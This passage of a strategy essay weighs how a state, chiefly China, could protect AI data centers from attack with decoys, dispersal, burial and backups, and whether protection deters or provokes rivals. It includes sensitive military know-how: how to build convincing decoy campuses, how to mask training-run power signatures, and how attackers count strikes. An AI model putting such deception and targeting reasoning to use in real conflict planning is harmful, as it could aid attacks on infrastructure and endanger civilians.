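The state would also keep 60 percent if it divided the same chips among ten real sites. That requires no deception, and all ten sites do useful work. Decoys therefore make sense mainly for a state that wants large clusters, for instance to train big models.

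### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its mainly Serbian army out of Kosovo. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND history, describes fake tanks made of milk-carton material, and wood-burning stoves with their chimneys tilted to look like guns. Some decoys contained water, which warmed in the sun and imitated a vehicle's heat on infrared cameras. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the army also built a fake bridge out of polyethylene near a real one. The army hid its real tanks in barns and forests or disguised them as haystacks.

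Haun (2019), who flew A-10 attack jets in the war, recalls in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that he saw more and more decoys as it went on. A-10 pilots searched for targets with binoculars from above 10,000 feet (3,000 meters) to avoid ground fire.

Estimates of the damage varied widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) lists four counts of the vehicles and guns that NATO hit or destroyed.

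| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had already cut an early claim of 150 tanks to 110 after finding that many of them were decoys. The remaining gap between NATO's and Newsweek's figures comes mostly from how each counted. NATO accepted a pilot's report if at least one other source, such as cockpit video, supported it. Newsweek used a draft report by investigators who had searched Kosovo for wrecks.

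A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, who had advised the US Air Force on its analysis of the war, argues that the investigators came too late. The Yugoslav army had until June 20 to withdraw and could take damaged vehicles with it, but the search began only in July. When Haun went back in 2010, villagers told him that the army or NATO peacekeepers had towed away several vehicles that A-10s had hit. But the investigators saw no drag marks, and Yugoslavia's arms control declarations listed only nine fewer battle tanks in 2000 than in 1999. The Yugoslav government had reason to understate its losses, but the true number of tanks destroyed was probably far below 93.

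Nobody knows how much decoys contributed to the errors. According to the magazine, only 25 of NATO's 1,102 confirmed strikes, about 2 percent, hit decoys. That figure is probably too low, because a video of a bomb hitting a good decoy could have been taken as confirmation of a real hit, and pilots reported nearly 900 other hits that NATO couldn't confirm. Hiding may well have saved more tanks than decoys did. Tank crews could switch off their engines and wait, since NATO had no army on the ground to force them into the open. A data center could also hide its heat by switching off its chips, but its research would stop.

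### Ukraine, Russia and Iran

Ukraine has used decoys heavily since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That summer it put out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks.

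The steel company Metinvest had delivered more than 250 mock-ups by autumn 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024). The mock-ups also help Ukraine find informers, presumably because a strike on one suggests somebody nearby reported it. Kyiv Post reports that Metinvest's copy of the American M777 howitzer, which has a sewer pipe for a barrel, costs about $1,000, while a real one costs around $4 million. Better imitations cost more. VOA (2023) puts a Czech company's inflatable decoys, some of which come with heat generators, at $10,000 to $100,000.

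The evidence that Russia wasted missiles on these decoys comes mostly from people who want to advertise them. *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports a manufacturer's claim that Russia had fired missiles costing about €1 million at a fake radar that cost $1,000. Metinvest says Russian forces have targeted hundreds of its decoys (Bell, Tarasova and Bairin, *True to life but without the price tag*). Neither figure is easy to check, but Ukraine's army kept ordering decoys, which suggests it finds them useful.

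Ukrainian air defense crews put more work into their decoys. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* explains that they stay near a fake Patriot battery, move its radar and launchers around, and tend to it after a strike so that the Russians think they hit something real. The article partly credits these methods for the survival of Ukraine's Patriot units over more than three years. Mobile units can use cruder decoys than units that stay in one place.

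Russia has also used decoys. It painted the outlines of bombers on its airfields, but satellite images soon showed they were fake. AP's *Operation False Target* reports that Russia mixes unarmed drones with armed ones to wear down Ukraine's air defenses, and that some of the decoys carry cameras to locate those defenses. An attacker could use decoy drones in the same way against the missile batteries around a data center.

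In the 2026 war, Iran's decoys made it harder for the United States to judge how well its strikes had worked. American intelligence believed that many of the sites the US had struck contained dummies, according to a New York Times report summarized in i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, based on the same report, adds that decoys and deep caves kept analysts from determining Iran's exact losses. In May, US intelligence estimated that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers, Ynet reports. The admiral in charge of the campaign rejected such assessments before Congress, according to Medill, a news service at Northwestern University.

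This is fairly good evidence that decoys, along with caves and fast repairs, can leave even the strongest attacker unsure of its results. It doesn't show how many bombs the decoys absorbed. Some of the best-known evidence for decoys is fake. Islam (2026), in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that the popular image was made with Google's AI tools.

### Why a data center is harder to imitate

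Most of these decoys imitated things that move. A launcher may be gone the next day, so an attacker who spots one has no earlier pictures of that spot to compare and little time to wait for better ones. A data center stays in one place, so a rival can photograph it from the first day of construction and correct a mistake years later. The deception has to remain convincing that whole time.

Pilots and missile crews also had to decide quickly. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war, said that his forces had "plenty of bombs for decoys" and that crews who circled to confirm a target would only expose themselves to enemy fire. Planners choosing which data centers to hit could take months and wait for a spy's report or another satellite pass. After the first strikes, they would have to decide more quickly which sites to hit again. A false campus might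 be most useful then, if repair crews treated it as real.

Fake guns need few convincing features, mainly the right shape and perhaps some heat. A fake large data center would have to imitate the power draw, heat, deliveries and staff of a real one. These signs would have to agree with one another and with whatever a spy might find in grid records or hear from a supplier.

Cheap decoys also work better against an attacker who is short of weapons. The US says it struck more than 11,000 targets in Iran in five weeks, so five false campuses in China wouldn't exhaust its supply of bombs. They would help only if something else limited the number of strikes, such as fear of a wider war with a nuclear power.

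### The price of a false campus

A convincing decoy campus would need nearly everything a real one has except the chips. The estimate below is for a site that appears to use 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power. The electricity price is Inner Mongolia's, about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, and the other figures are rough assumptions.

| Feature | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, roads and fences | $200 million | |
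| Working substation and power line | $100 million | |
| Cooling units with moving fans | $200 million | |
| Electric heaters in place of chips | $20 million | |
| Generators, some of them dummies | $20 million | |
| Electricity for 100 MW, day and night | | $44 million |
| 200 staff, guards and delivery drivers | | $10 million |
| Total | $540 million | $54 million |

Over five years this comes to about $810 million. A real 100 MW site would cost around $3.8 billion at the price of Horinger's first building, so the decoy costs about a fifth as much. Five decoy campuses would cost about $4 billion, which is affordable for a program that China considers vital. They would also need none of the advanced chips that China lacks, and it has plenty of the concrete and electricity they would use.

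The cost ratio is still much worse for the defender than in Ukraine, where a $1,000 mock-up can draw a million-dollar missile. A strike with ten cruise missiles at $2 million each costs $20 million, so each false campus would cost about 40 times as much as the strike it absorbed. It would help the defender by using up one of the attacker's limited number of strikes.

The operator could save electricity by running the heaters only when a known satellite passed overhead, but anyone with the grid records would notice. China could also save money on construction by using some of the half-empty data centers in its western provinces as decoys. Their owners and neighbors know they are half empty, though, and most of the buildings would need new power and cooling equipment to pass for AI sites.

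Sales figures would not necessarily expose the deception. If a rival thought that five false campuses were full of Huawei's current chips, it would estimate that they held about 310,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is roughly half of the 910Cs sold by March 2026 that are not at Horinger or the VNET campus. Once the rival found where those chips really were, its total count would exceed the number sold.

People are a greater danger to the secret. Hundreds of builders and technicians would see that the racks never arrived, or that they held heaters. A photograph from inside could expose one campus, and someone who had worked on all five could expose the whole $4 billion scheme.

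### Real buildings with uncertain contents

A state can avoid most of these problems by using real data centers as decoys for one another. It would build many similar sites, fill most of them with older chips or ordinary servers, and keep the rival from learning which ones hold the best chips. The older equipment gives off real heat, needs real staff and earns money, and China has plenty of it to hide its best chips among.

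An observer can learn little about the quality of a site's chips from its power use. If two sites drew the same power and gave off the same heat, one with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would have about two and a half times the compute of one with Huawei's current chips.

Suppose a state has ten such buildings at separate sites and keeps its best chips in two of them. An attacker who strikes five at random, with an 80 percent chance of success at each, leaves an average of 60 percent of the best chips intact. The formula gives the same result with N equal to 2 and D equal to 8. An attacker who knew which two buildings held the best chips could aim all five strikes at them, leaving an average of only about 2 percent intact. With this approach, however, every successful strike destroys a working data center, including some that might serve banks or hospitals.

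Even experienced observers find it difficult to judge from the outside what a building contains. Haun attacked a metal barn in Kosovo because heavy-vehicle tracks led to it from empty earthworks like those that sheltered tanks. Witnesses he met 11 years later confirmed his strikes on vehicles he could see, but did not support his report about the barn.

A data center reveals more about what is inside than a barn does. The newest racks often need liquid cooling, which can change the equipment outside, so a building without cooling towers may look like one full of ordinary servers, as at Horinger. Power use can also reveal a training run, because thousands of chips pause together to exchange results and their demand can jump up and down within seconds. At a site that serves customers, demand rises and falls over the day with their activity. Operators can smooth out the jumps by using batteries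 or running meaningless calculations.

Giving every building the same cooling equipment would remove the most visible clue. If this cost an extra $1 million per megawatt, which is a guess, fitting out eight ordinary 100 MW buildings would cost $800 million, about as much as one false campus over five years. The state would also have to send similar trucks and staff to all ten sites, and let very few people see the list of what each one holds.

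Moving the best chips from time to time would make old leaks about their location less useful. In 1979 President Carter approved a similar plan to shuttle 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to target every shelter. President Reagan dropped it in 1981 after objections to its cost and the land it needed. Missiles can sit idle in a shelter, but a training cluster loses weeks of work each time engineers take it apart and reconnect it. A state could therefore move its chips perhaps once every year or two, when it was replacing equipment anyway.

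Cheap decoys like Ukraine's would suit the equipment around a data center better than the data center itself. Air-defense batteries and trailers carrying spare generators can move, so an attacker has to find them quickly. If a state had too few batteries to defend all its sites, it could put convincing fakes at some of them for a tiny fraction of the price of real ones. The attacker might then fire missiles at the fakes or send a larger force than it needed.

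## What protection costs in research speed

Burial costs years, long-distance training costs a few percent of the compute, and spare transformers cost money. One way to compare these costs is to work out how much each slows AI research. A simple formula does this:

speed = C^a

C is the state's compute as a fraction of what it would have without protection. Speed is the pace of its AI research as a fraction of what it would be in peacetime without protection. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly research depends on compute. Halving the compute halves the speed if a is 1, but leaves 71 percent of the speed if a is 0.5.

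The formula holds the other input, research labor, constant. That labor comes from human researchers and, increasingly, from AI agents, which also run on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. A state that loses chips therefore loses some of its research labor too, and *a* should rise as agents do more of the work.

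### How much research depends on compute

How developers spend their money can help estimate *a*. A developer that spends well shifts money between chips and staff until an extra dollar would buy the same amount of research from either. Cunningham and colleagues show that 1 percent more of an input then raises research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training leading models, which leaves up to two-thirds for compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also use about two-thirds.

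Doubling research effort may not double progress, because teams working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a penalty for this duplication. If the penalty lowered the exponent by a quarter, a figure invented here for illustration, an exponent of two-thirds would fall to 0.5. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* assumes 0.5 as its starting value.

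Other estimates fall on both sides of 0.5. Forecasters who polled AI researchers assume that ten times as much experimental compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, so a is about 0.4. A newer calculation with the same forecasting model cuts compute for training and AI agents as well as for experiments. With a tenth of the compute, progress between two milestones takes about six times as long (80 percent range 3.5 to 8), so a is about 0.78. The higher figure is more relevant to an attack on data centers, because an attack would destroy chips regardless of their use.

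Economists also disagree about whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labor can easily replace compute and near 0 if it can't. Measuring compute as a simple total gave 2.58. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models gave roughly 0. The results differ because the best models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even though computing itself became cheaper.

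We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. They call the earlier findings inconclusive and suggest asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning compute budgets to research teams at random.

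Two things suggest that *a* is fairly high for China. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. China also can't buy as many advanced chips as it wants, so an extra chip is probably worth more to its researchers than its price. But a follower can copy methods that the leader has already tested, which saves some experiments. The examples below use *a* = 0.5, but any value from 0.4 to 0.8 is defensible.

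### Why delay costs more than inefficiency

Opening sites late slows research because the state's compute would have grown in the meantime. Suppose that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI finds for worldwide chip sales, but protection makes every new site open two years late. Once the delay has taken full effect, the state has the compute it would otherwise have had two years earlier. That is 1/2.5², or 16 percent, of its undelayed level. If a is 0.5, its research runs at 40 percent of the unprotected speed.

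The table compares this with smaller costs. The last column shows how long a delay would use up the same amount of compute.

| Cost of protection | Compute left | Research speed | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent longer training, as with fast fiber between distant sites | 95% | 98% | 19 days |
| Loss of 20 percent of compute | 80% | 89% | 3 months |
| Six-month delay, for example from secrecy | 63% | 80% | 6 months |
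| Two-year delay, for example from burial | 16% | 40% | 2 years |

Even the 2 percent in the top row is probably too high, because it is calculated as if all the state's compute went into runs split between sites. Most experiments fit at one site and avoid the overhead. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that final training runs use a minority of research compute at Chinese companies too.

The last column doesn't depend on the exponent a, so the dispute over a doesn't affect the ranking. Losing a fifth of the compute is as bad as opening every site three months late, so a planner should accept a design that wastes 10 percent of the chips if it saves three months of construction.

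How much research speed is left after a two-year delay depends on how fast compute grows. The newest figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in total compute capacity in a year, which would leave 38 percent of the speed instead of 40. China's official total grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, which would leave 36 percent. The average since 2022, which Epoch AI puts at 3.3-fold a year, would leave only 30 percent. Growth might also slow. If compute only doubled each year, half the speed would be left.

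A program at 40 percent speed would eventually stop falling further behind. It reaches each level of compute two years late, so if its staff and methods were also two years behind, it would trail its unprotected path by two years. In a related model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. A late program whose compute grows as fast as before would therefore eventually improve as fast as before. The 40 percent figure describes the first years after the delay takes hold, before the program benefits from working on problems that others found easier or have already solved.

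### Three ways to build a gigawatt

A one-gigawatt program costs about $38 billion at the price of Huawei's first AI building at Horinger. An older American estimate from Epoch AI implies about $24 billion, including $15 billion for servers. The table compares three ways of building the program, using the higher figure. In all three, the attacker makes about ten strikes, each with an 80 percent chance of success.

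| Package | Money | Build delay | Speed before an attack | Surviving share of compute | Speed after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few large surface sites | $38 billion | None | 100% | 10% | 32% |
| 23 dispersed sites with backups and spare power | About $3 billion more | About 1 month | 90% | 65% | 72% |
| Buried sites | About $4 billion more | About 2 years | 40% | 90% | 38% |

Ten strikes on five large surface sites would leave only 4 percent of the compute. The table shows 10 percent remaining because some chips would be at smaller sites that the attacker ignored. The 10 percent figure matches the 90 percent loss from the harshest single strike in the simulation described earlier.

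**Dispersed sites.** The extra $3 billion consists of $1.9 billion for separate buildings (at the invented rate of 5 percent used earlier), $0.4 billion for fiber, $0.2 billion for transformer shelters and spares, and $0.5 billion for second grid connections, which is a guess. Backups of the model weights cost almost nothing. If the money comes out of the budget for chips, the state has 7 percent less compute. The 5 percent training overhead and a delay of one month reduce this further:

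0.93 × 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.82

The square root of 0.82 is about 0.9. China might lose less, because it is short of chips rather than building materials, and spending on buildings may not reduce the number of chips it can get. If it doesn't, China's speed would be 94 percent.

The delay of one month is also a guess. Small sites need more permits and more construction teams, but they may get electricity sooner. Epoch AI reports that grid operators in the United States take over 55 months to process connection requests for 200 megawatts or more. The network between the sites could take the longest to build, in which case a state can open the sites and use them separately until the fiber is ready.

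**Buried sites.** The assumed delay of two years for a new cavern falls between the low case of 1 year and the middle case of 2.6 years. The table leaves out the extra cost because it would lower research speed only from 40 to 38 percent. The surviving share of 90 percent assumes that the owner can quickly restore power and cooling after an attack, which seems optimistic given what happened at Fordow.

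A two-year delay leaves the buried program with 16 percent of the compute it could have had, even before any attack. An attack that destroys nearly all of an unprotected program's chips leaves it with 10 percent. The delay is therefore certain to do almost as much harm as such an attack would.

These figures exclude the time that researchers lose to security rules, which can slow the whole program, not just its use of chips. A 10 percent slowdown from waiting for approvals and clearances would set research back as much as losing 19 percent of the compute.

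### The chance of attack that justifies protection

A state has to weigh a certain loss of speed in peacetime against a possible gain after an attack. Let p be the chance of an attack and c the protected program's speed before one. After an attack, the protected program keeps a fraction s of its speed, and an unprotected program has speed r. The average speeds are

protected: (1 − p) × c + p × c × s

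unprotected: (1 − p) × 1 + p × r

Without an attack, protection costs 1 − c. With an attack, it gains cs − r. Protection gives the higher average when

p > (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + (cs − r))

If research speed scales with the square root of compute, an unprotected program that keeps 10 percent of its compute after an attack runs at 0.32 of its original speed. Dispersed sites run at 0.9 of that original speed without an attack. After an attack they keep 65 percent of their compute, which reduces their speed to about 0.72. Dispersal therefore loses 0.1 if there is no attack and gains 0.4 if there is one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of attack exceeds 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent. Buried sites run at only 0.4 without an attack and keep 95 percent of that speed after one. Burial loses 0.6 if there is no attack and gains only 0.06 if there is one, so the chance of attack would have to exceed about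 91 percent.

Protection is somewhat easier to justify when we measure research speed instead of compute. In the introductory example, protection used 20 percent of the compute, and the break-even chance was about one in three. With the same numbers and a = 0.5, the break-even chance falls to 22 percent.

The choice between the packages depends little on *a*. Raising *a* from 0.4 to 0.78 increases the break-even chance for dispersal from 18 to 26 percent and leaves it close to 90 percent for burial. A higher *a* makes lost compute more harmful both before and after an attack, so the two effects largely cancel.

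The build delay matters far more. If a state could bury its sites with a delay of only six months, the break-even chance would fall to 32 percent, and with a one-year delay it would be 57 percent. Beyond about 2.4 years, burial is never worthwhile, because the unprotected program is faster even after an attack. The middle case for a new cavern is a delay of 2.6 years, which is past that point. Burial with a two-year delay is also never worthwhile if only half the buried chips have power and cooling after an attack.

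The value of dispersal depends most on how many strikes the attacker can make. If the attacker can make 23, one for each site, 20 percent of the compute survives on average, and the break-even chance rises from 20 to 55 percent.

A 20 percent chance of a large physical attack is a high threshold for China in peacetime, but it is easier to reach if Chinese leaders think a war over Taiwan is likely. They could justify the parts of the package that slow research least at much lower odds. If backups and spare transformers slowed research by 0.5 percent and raised its speed after an attack by only 5 percentage points, they would be worthwhile at a 9 percent chance of attack.

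### The timing of an attack

The formula assumes that an attack comes at the start and that its effects last for the whole period planners care about. In practice, an unprotected program runs at full speed until the attack. Afterward, it still has its discoveries if it kept backups, and it recovers as new chips arrive.

Suppose the planning period is five years, a state needs two years to replace its losses and, for simplicity, all the lost capacity returns at once when those two years end. Even an attack that was certain to happen would then slow the program for only 40 percent of the planning period. Dispersal would be worth the lost research speed only if the chance of attack exceeded 50 percent, and burying everything would never be worth it. Repeated attacks would make the losses last longer and so strengthen the case for protection.

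The value of a protective measure also depends on how soon it takes effect. A cavern that takes four years to open gives no protection against an attack in the third year. Each dispersed site helps once it opens, and a backup helps from the day it is made.

### Moving underground in stages

A state can avoid most of the research slowdown from burying chips by running them above ground while crews dig. Suppose it prepares a cavern for a fifth of its chips, spends 2 percent of a year's budget on the digging, and loses two months of those chips' work during the move. Over the year, it loses about 5 percent of its compute and less than 3 percent of its research speed.

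If an attack then destroys 90 percent of the compute on the surface and 10 percent of the compute underground, 26 percent of the total survives, and the program runs at about half its former speed instead of 32 percent of it. The break-even chance is about 13 percent, compared with 91 percent for a program that waits for its caverns.

At odds between 13 and about 25 percent, such a reserve gives a higher average speed than either full dispersal or no protection. Above 25 percent, dispersal does better because it saves more compute. But the reserve must keep growing with the rest of the program. If the rest grows 2.5-fold in a year and the reserve doesn't grow, the buried share falls from 20 to about 9 percent.

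### What a fast takeoff would change

A two-year delay would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, once AI has automated AI research, better software could raise efficiency by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. If a leader made ten years of progress in one year, a follower six months behind would be missing five years of progress.

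Limited compute might prevent such a rapid takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an argument based on American manufacturing, where labor can only partly replace capital. If AI research is similar and compute stays fixed, software progress can never exceed about six times today's speed, however many AI researchers a developer runs. A milder version of this assumption raises the limit to about 30 times.

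Cunningham and colleagues don't think that AI progress sustains its own acceleration yet. They calculate that it would if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 percent, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff that probably exaggerates the benefit. They say the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out an acceleration soon. They also cite Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

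An underground campus begun now would open in mid-2031 in the middle case, well after that date. A state that kept its chips in storage until the campus opened would go through the takeoff with far less compute than it could have had. In one forecast, superintelligence arrives 16 months after AI that automates coding. With a sixth of the compute, the same progress would take about five and a half years if a is 0.78.

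A fast takeoff also makes an attack more damaging, since a strike that delays a program by a year could leave it many years behind in capability. The state would have good reason to pay for protection it can finish within months, such as backups, spare parts and a small reserve in an existing mine, and less reason to start a large cavern that might open too late.

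## Whether protection deters an attack or invites one

The break-even calculations treat the chance of attack as fixed, but a rival deciding whether to attack will consider how much it could destroy and how long it has left to act, and protection changes both. Some strategists think a fortified program discourages attack because the attack would probably fail. Others think fortification alarms the rival and gives it a reason to strike before the work is finished. Most of these strategists assume that the leader is fortifying, so their arguments need adjusting for a state that is behind.

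### The case for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree not to fortify their data centers. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one. A side that could shoot down most incoming missiles might have dared to strike first, and its opponent would have built more missiles to get through. Both sides could avoid these dangers by staying vulnerable. Similarly, the deterrence system the three propose, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), only works if rivals can sabotage any large AI project.

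The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defenses. It still let both sides put their own missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Many strategists thought this made war less likely, because an enemy that couldn't destroy the weapons gained little by attacking first. Cold War logic can therefore support hardening data centers as well as leaving them exposed. But an AI program, unlike a missile in a silo, becomes more dangerous as it improves, so a rival may not be willing to leave it alone.

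A reply defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, lists ways to keep AI projects vulnerable as technology changes. States could keep their compute in a few places, let rivals see how much they have and what they use it for, and leave it unhardened. Some of these steps need agreement, but the reply suggests that one state could probably impose others alone, for instance by threatening to sabotage anyone who tries to build a large underground data center. The builder would then be most at risk of attack during construction.

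Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state responded to such pressure by hardening its program and rejecting demands for transparency, even after other states had begun to escalate, those states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." A threat of sabotage can also slow a program even if nobody carries it out, because the expense of hardening drains resources from research, an effect Hendrycks and Khoja see as an advantage of the threat.

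### The case for making attacks fail

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite course, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, keeps rivals unsure of its progress and of where to strike, and commits in advance to massive retaliation. The first two measures deter by denial, making an attack unlikely to succeed, and the third deters by punishment. They call the strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. According to the reply under their essay, a state could escape MAIM in this way, but the threat of all-out retaliation is destabilizing.

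In his later essay, Delaney gives different advice depending on which outcome the reader prefers. Readers who prefer MAIM should want data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. They should also want developers to stop short of Security Level 5, so that rivals can see what is going on and use hackers instead of missiles. Readers who would rather see the United States race ahead should want it to harden data centers early, invest in training across sites, threaten severe retaliation, and credibly assure China that the United States won't use its lead to crush it. In either case, Delaney recommends research on verifying agreements.

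Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards (MARS), a proposal from a nuclear reactor entrepreneur, aims to keep the peace through redundancy. It argues that fear of coming second tempts states to destroy a rival's AI infrastructure while they still can. If both sides hardened their infrastructure and spread it widely, eventually even beyond Earth, strikes would be more expensive and less effective. The proposal also notes that bombing a data center can't erase a model that has copies elsewhere. An attacker may be satisfied with destroying the chips, however. The entrepreneur, whose business would benefit from scattered sites that need their own power, concedes that MARS could make people more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

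The modelers who simulated strikes on compute expect attacks to cause the hardened race that MAIM's supporters want to avoid. The attacked government would probably disperse its leading projects to hardened sites under military or intelligence control and give priority to AI that could defeat the attacker. Similarly, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons, with far more staff and money than before.

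### What the rival weighs

A simple inequality shows how protection can both deter and provoke. Suppose a rival attacks if

L × V > E

The rival would attack if L × V were greater than E, where L is the share of the program it expects to destroy, V is the value it places on destroying the whole program, and E is what it expects to lose by attacking, allowing for the risk of a wider war. By the earlier estimates for ten strikes, L is 0.9 for a few large surface sites, 0.35 for 23 dispersed sites and 0.1 for buried ones. The rival would therefore attack the large sites only if V were more than about 1.1 times E, the dispersed sites only if it were more than about 2.9 times E, and the buried sites only if it were more than 10 times E.

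Fortifying alarms the rival, which may raise V. Finished dispersal would make an attack more likely only if V rose by a factor of more than 2.6, and finished burial only if V rose by a factor of more than nine. Those are large increases, so completed protection probably deters an attack. The danger comes earlier, while crews are still digging, because L remains at 0.9 and any alarm the digging causes makes an attack more attractive. A rival that would have preferred to wait also knows it will soon lose its best chance.

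Dispersal also raises E. Destroying 90 percent of the compute at 23 equal sites takes about 38 strikes if each has an 80 percent chance of success. The strike modelers consider an attack much more plausible when hitting a handful of targets is enough, because the attacker could use insiders instead of missiles, or present the strike as a limited action and offer to negotiate. Few governments would believe that an attack involving about 38 strikes was limited.

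### Whether a state can finish before its rival reacts

Most protective measures are either quick or hard to tell from ordinary construction. The exception is large-scale burial.

| Measure | Time to complete | What a rival would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of model weights | Days | Almost nothing |
| Spare transformers and concrete shelters | Months | Routine purchases and some building work |
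| Dispersed 100-megawatt sites | About a year each | New data centers like those China builds anyway |
| A 100-megawatt cavern | Ten months of digging, then fitting out | About 120 truckloads of rubble a day |
| A one-gigawatt cavern | About four and a half years | About 400 truckloads of rubble a day |

States don't always attack a protected site when they notice it. Western governments watched Iran dig at Fordow for years and let the plant open, although its entrances would have been easy to bomb. Iran has been building at Pickaxe Mountain for six years, and the site has escaped attack in two wars. But Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and a Syrian reactor in 2007, before either began operating. Israel had a deadline in both cases, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

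A large cavern would give a rival a similar deadline, since the chips would be much harder to reach once they were inside. But China has nuclear weapons, and an attacker who bombed an empty cavern would risk war while destroying only tunnels. The attacker would do more damage by striking the chips still above ground. The threat in the reply is therefore more believable if it means secretly tampering with the cavern's equipment than if it means bombing the site.

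### Whether protection looks defensive

A bunker can alarm a rival that fears the AI program inside it, even though the bunker itself can't attack anyone. If the rival worries about domination, or about an AI that escapes its owner's control, the bunker takes away its means of stopping the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. However, they infer hostile intent only when a state also refuses transparency and ignores earlier pressure. A state that shelters its transformers and answers questions about its clusters wouldn't fit that description. It could also point out that Iran's drones gave every data center owner a reason to want protection.

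Openness carries a risk, because inspectors who confirm what a site is doing also learn where its cooling plant and ventilation shafts are. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, sees a circular problem for the rival too. It would have to threaten an attack to get inspections, but without inspections it can't tell whether the attack is justified. Threats can also make inspections harder to get, as they have in Iran.

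If a rival can't observe a state's AI progress, it may judge that progress by construction instead. It could then mistake a new power line running into a mountain for evidence of a secret breakthrough, even if the cavern held only a reserve cluster. Concealment makes this worse, because a state that hides its clusters to protect them can't use them to show that it is doing nothing alarming, and a rival that discovers one will wonder how many more there are.

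### Where a blocked attacker turns

Protection may also change what an attacker targets. Abecassis argues that denial is usually more stable than punishment, but doubts that sabotage can deny a determined state its AI. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that thinks its survival is at stake will carry on, and its rival will have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, or even general war. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He had not seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development. The games are weak evidence on their own, but attacks in the strike simulation also caused delay rather than denial.

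Real attackers do switch targets. According to a Ukrainian member of parliament, Russia stopped trying to break concrete shelters and hit less protected transformers instead. Israel couldn't destroy Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow on its own, and in June 2025 it killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists and bombed workshops that made centrifuge parts. But assassins were killing Iranian nuclear scientists as early as 2010, before Fordow opened, so Israel may not have chosen these targets because the plant was buried. Delaney considers a more extreme response to hardened sites: a few nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which he thinks could set AI back by years. No government would do this to a nuclear power except in desperation.

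Isolating networks raises the same concern in a milder form, because a rival that can't hack a program may use violence instead. Suppose a state faces a 30 percent chance of covert sabotage that would delay its program by six months. Isolation blocks the sabotage, but one time in ten the blocked attacker uses missiles instead, causing a two-year delay. With these invented numbers, isolation reduces the expected delay from 1.8 months to 0.7, though the calculation leaves out the deaths and the danger of a larger war.

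Sabotage endangers fewer civilians when data centers are in remote places, which is why Delaney suggests such sites to people who want sabotage to remain possible. But an attacker also has less reason to hold back if few people live nearby. Many of China's western data centers are already in remote places.

### When the trailing state protects itself

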